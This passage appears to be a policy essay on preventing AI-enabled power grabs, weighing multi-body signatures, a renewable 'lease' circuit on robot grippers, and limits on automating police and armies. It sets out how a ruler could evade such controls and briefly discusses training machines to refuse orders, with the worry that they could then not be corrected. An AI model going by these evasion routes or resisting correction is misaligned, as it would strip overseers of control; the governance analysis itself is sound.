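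In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that some researchers worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state, while still others think economic forces could concentrate power without anybody planning it. Who should hold a key to halt the fleet depends partly on which of these views is right. The government should have a key if the company is the main threat, but it shouldn't have the only one if the head of state is. A city or country that can't tell which is more likely should avoid any arrangement in which either the company or the government can both run the fleet and prevent others from stopping it.

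### Could separate bodies refuse, stage by stage?

Every stage of a rollout could need signatures from three bodies, such as the police, an elected council and a court-appointed inspector. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* similarly proposes that military AI should need several independent authorisations for any extreme action.

Five stages with three signatures each would give people 15 chances to refuse. By some accounts, one such refusal prevented a nuclear attack in 1962, when the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and Vasily Arkhipov, another officer aboard, would not agree.

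If three bodies must all sign at each of five stages, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a harmful version each time, the version has a 21 per cent chance of passing every stage. With one signature before a single release, it would have a 90 per cent chance. Requiring only two of the three signatures at each stage raises the chance from 21 to about 87 per cent, so this seemingly small concession to efficiency removes most of the protection.

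The three bodies' independence is also doubtful. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the ruler has appointed loyal people to all three, the unanimous rule lets the harmful version through 76 per cent of the time. The signers are more likely to refuse at stage four than at stage one only if they have learned something in between, so the law would have to give them the injury records directly. They would also need fixed terms that outlast the rollout, or the ruler could replace anyone who refused, as the Chinese army replaced General Xu.

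Honest mistakes add up in the same way. If each body wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good updates, about a quarter of them will be held up by at least one body. A body that refuses an update should therefore send it back with reasons, and urgent security patches that leave the use of force unchanged could go through a shorter approval process.

A bigger gap is that a ruler may not need an update, because the existing software might do what he wants if he gives it a new list of suspects or declares a square a restricted area. The signatures would therefore have to cover such lists and orders too. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that having a person "in the loop" is too weak a safeguard, and asks for four properties in the design itself. Staff must be able to reject an output and to trace the model and data behind it, the system must send serious cases to higher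 review, and no output may trigger force directly. The last requirement would rule out the patrol robots altogether. It would preserve people's ability to refuse, but only if the city employed enough people to review each case properly.

Developers could also train the machines to refuse some orders. Some commenters on the coup report favour this, as an extension of the training that stops today's models from helping to build bombs. Others worry that nobody could then correct a machine whose values turned out to be wrong. Governments may also object to built-in refusals. In the dispute over Claude, the appeals court's majority treated a supplier's built-in refusals as a reason to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting.

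*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow the kind of human disobedience that helped avoid nuclear war. Parsons (2025), in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, argues that political neutrality itself requires officers to disobey civilian leaders in some extraordinary circumstances. A rule that requires human signatures gives officers a chance to refuse, but it can't ensure that they will have the courage to do so.

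### Keeping the rule in force

A law alone won't restrain a ruler who can change it. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but think some would be harder to remove, such as restrictions that the technology enforces.

For a robot fleet, the most promising version is a lease that all three bodies have to keep renewing. Each gripper would have a separate circuit that disables it unless fresh signatures keep arriving from the police, the council and the court's inspector. If the ruler dissolved the council, its signatures would stop and the grippers would stop working, so he would gain nothing by abolishing a body that opposed him. To keep the grippers working, he would have to take over the council and its key, or replace the circuits in 10,000 robots. Replacing the circuits would take many technicians and perhaps months,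 which would give people time to notice and object.

This design fails in predictable ways. An invader could disarm the country by bombing the council chamber, which is another case of the always/never dilemma. A national army could keep reserve signers in other cities, but each extra key is another that a thief or plotter could steal. A ruler who controls the factory could also build new robots without the circuit.

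A disputed election would be especially difficult. *Pathways to Collapse* warns that a faction in control of essential government systems could exploit them in a constitutional crisis or contested succession without an open coup. Under a lease that all three bodies must renew, the machines would stop if the bodies backed different winners. That is probably the best outcome for a police fleet, since human officers can still keep order and neither side can use the machines against the other. It could be disastrous for an army facing an invasion, so external defence needs different terms, and a ruler will be tempted to call his opponents foreign agents so that those terms apply.

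Because any safeguard can fail, a country might also limit how much of its force it automates. If robots make up a tenth of a city's police and soldiers, a ruler still depends on people for the rest, and those people can refuse orders. If robots make up nine-tenths, he may no longer need the people. No one knows where between those figures this restraint disappears, and it probably depends on the machines' effectiveness as well as their number.

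Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have reason to support strong protections while they don't know who would benefit from a coup. A governing party that expects to lose an election one day might accept a council veto over its own robots, because the veto would also bind its opponents when they took over. That reason weakens once one side is confident that it will always control the robots.
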